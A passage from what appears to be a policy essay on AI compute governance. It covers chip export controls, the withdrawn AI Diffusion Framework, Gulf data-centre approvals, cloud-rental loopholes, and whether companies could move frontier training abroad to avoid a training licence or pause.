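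Large training runs are harder to hide than small ones. China's underground cryptocurrency miners avoided detection by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites. A gigawatt campus needs its own substation, and satellites can photograph it. A 26-megawatt run could go unnoticed among other customers in a colocation data centre, so a government would have to learn about it from the companies that rent out the machines. The customer checks proposed in California's SB 1047 could have helped the state do that.

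### Rules on chips

Chip export controls already determine where AI data centres can be built, as people fear AI safety laws will. The most ambitious of these controls was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office.

The framework sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Norway, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country had a limit of roughly 50,000 leading chips until 2027, enough for a site of perhaps 70 to 100 megawatts. Large cloud operators could get permission to exceed a country's limit if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

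The groups did not match differences in AI law. Spain was among the allies and Portugal was not, although the AI Act applies in both. A developer choosing between them would have had to consider the chip limit, while the act would have made no difference to the choice. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, so a company could not have freely sent such a model, even its own, to a data centre outside the allied countries.

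Nobody knows how far the framework would have moved construction, because the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Industry had argued that such tight limits were counterproductive, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. The administration returned to negotiating with individual countries. The law firm still describes chip supply as a major influence on where companies build.

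The Gulf campuses show how those negotiations work. In the same week as the withdrawal, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, including one gigawatt for a project led by OpenAI and its partners. In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A gigawatt site holds far more chips than that, so the campuses still depended on later approvals. No AI safety law has had as much influence over a site as these chip approvals.

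Export controls restrict the location of chips more effectively than their use. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), a Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip can still rent one from a cloud operator. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June, responds to this problem by making it easier for operators to report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department. Amodei's proposal to block China's remote access would go further. If rented access stayed open, it would weaken a training licence in the same way, since a developer could use foreign machines without exporting any hardware.

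In November 2026 Trump talked of stopping American companies from building AI data centres abroad (Hale 2026, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*). Such a ban would apply to the companies themselves, so they could not avoid it by buying chips from another supplier. It would conflict with the administration's plan to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and with the Gulf agreements. It would also close the easiest way round an American training licence, although an American company might still be able to rent space in a foreign-owned building.

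### What a training haven would need

To be a haven from a training licence or pause, a place would need enough advanced chips, the power to run them, a connection good enough to send out the finished model, freedom from the authority of the country that imposed the restriction, and customers who could still buy the product.

A network connection is the easiest requirement for a training site abroad to meet. HavenCo, the data-hosting company on Sealand, struggled with its connection, but a training site needs only one good link. Many small states couldn't supply enough power for a very large training run, but most could for a run close to 10^26 operations.

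A company would struggle to find a country that offers both chips and freedom from American rules, because the US government can attach conditions to chip exports. Norway has power, connections and easy access to chips, but an American company that trained there would still have its head office, staff and bank accounts in the United States. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the location of the servers did not matter. To escape American rules, a company would have to move its whole business abroad, which is much harder than renting computers there. The Emirates would also be a poor refuge, because their supply of chips depends on US approval.

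Governments could remove the last condition by refusing to admit any model trained without a licence. The EU already asks developers to follow its copyright policy wherever they train, and a training licence could work the same way. This would not deter developers that give their models away or use them only for their own research.

China comes closest to meeting all five conditions, though mainly for Chinese developers. It has abundant power, a huge home market and courts outside American control. It does not have enough of the best chips, and its supply depends partly on American policy. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that export controls were still in dispute when President Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Looser controls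 would let Chinese developers gain more ground during an American pause.

If American companies stopped their largest training runs, China's share of the world's AI training would rise even if no data centre moved and China did no additional training. Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin mining rose in the same way when machines in China were shut down. Preventing companies from moving their computing abroad would not stop this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps and warns that it would be hard to verify their compliance.
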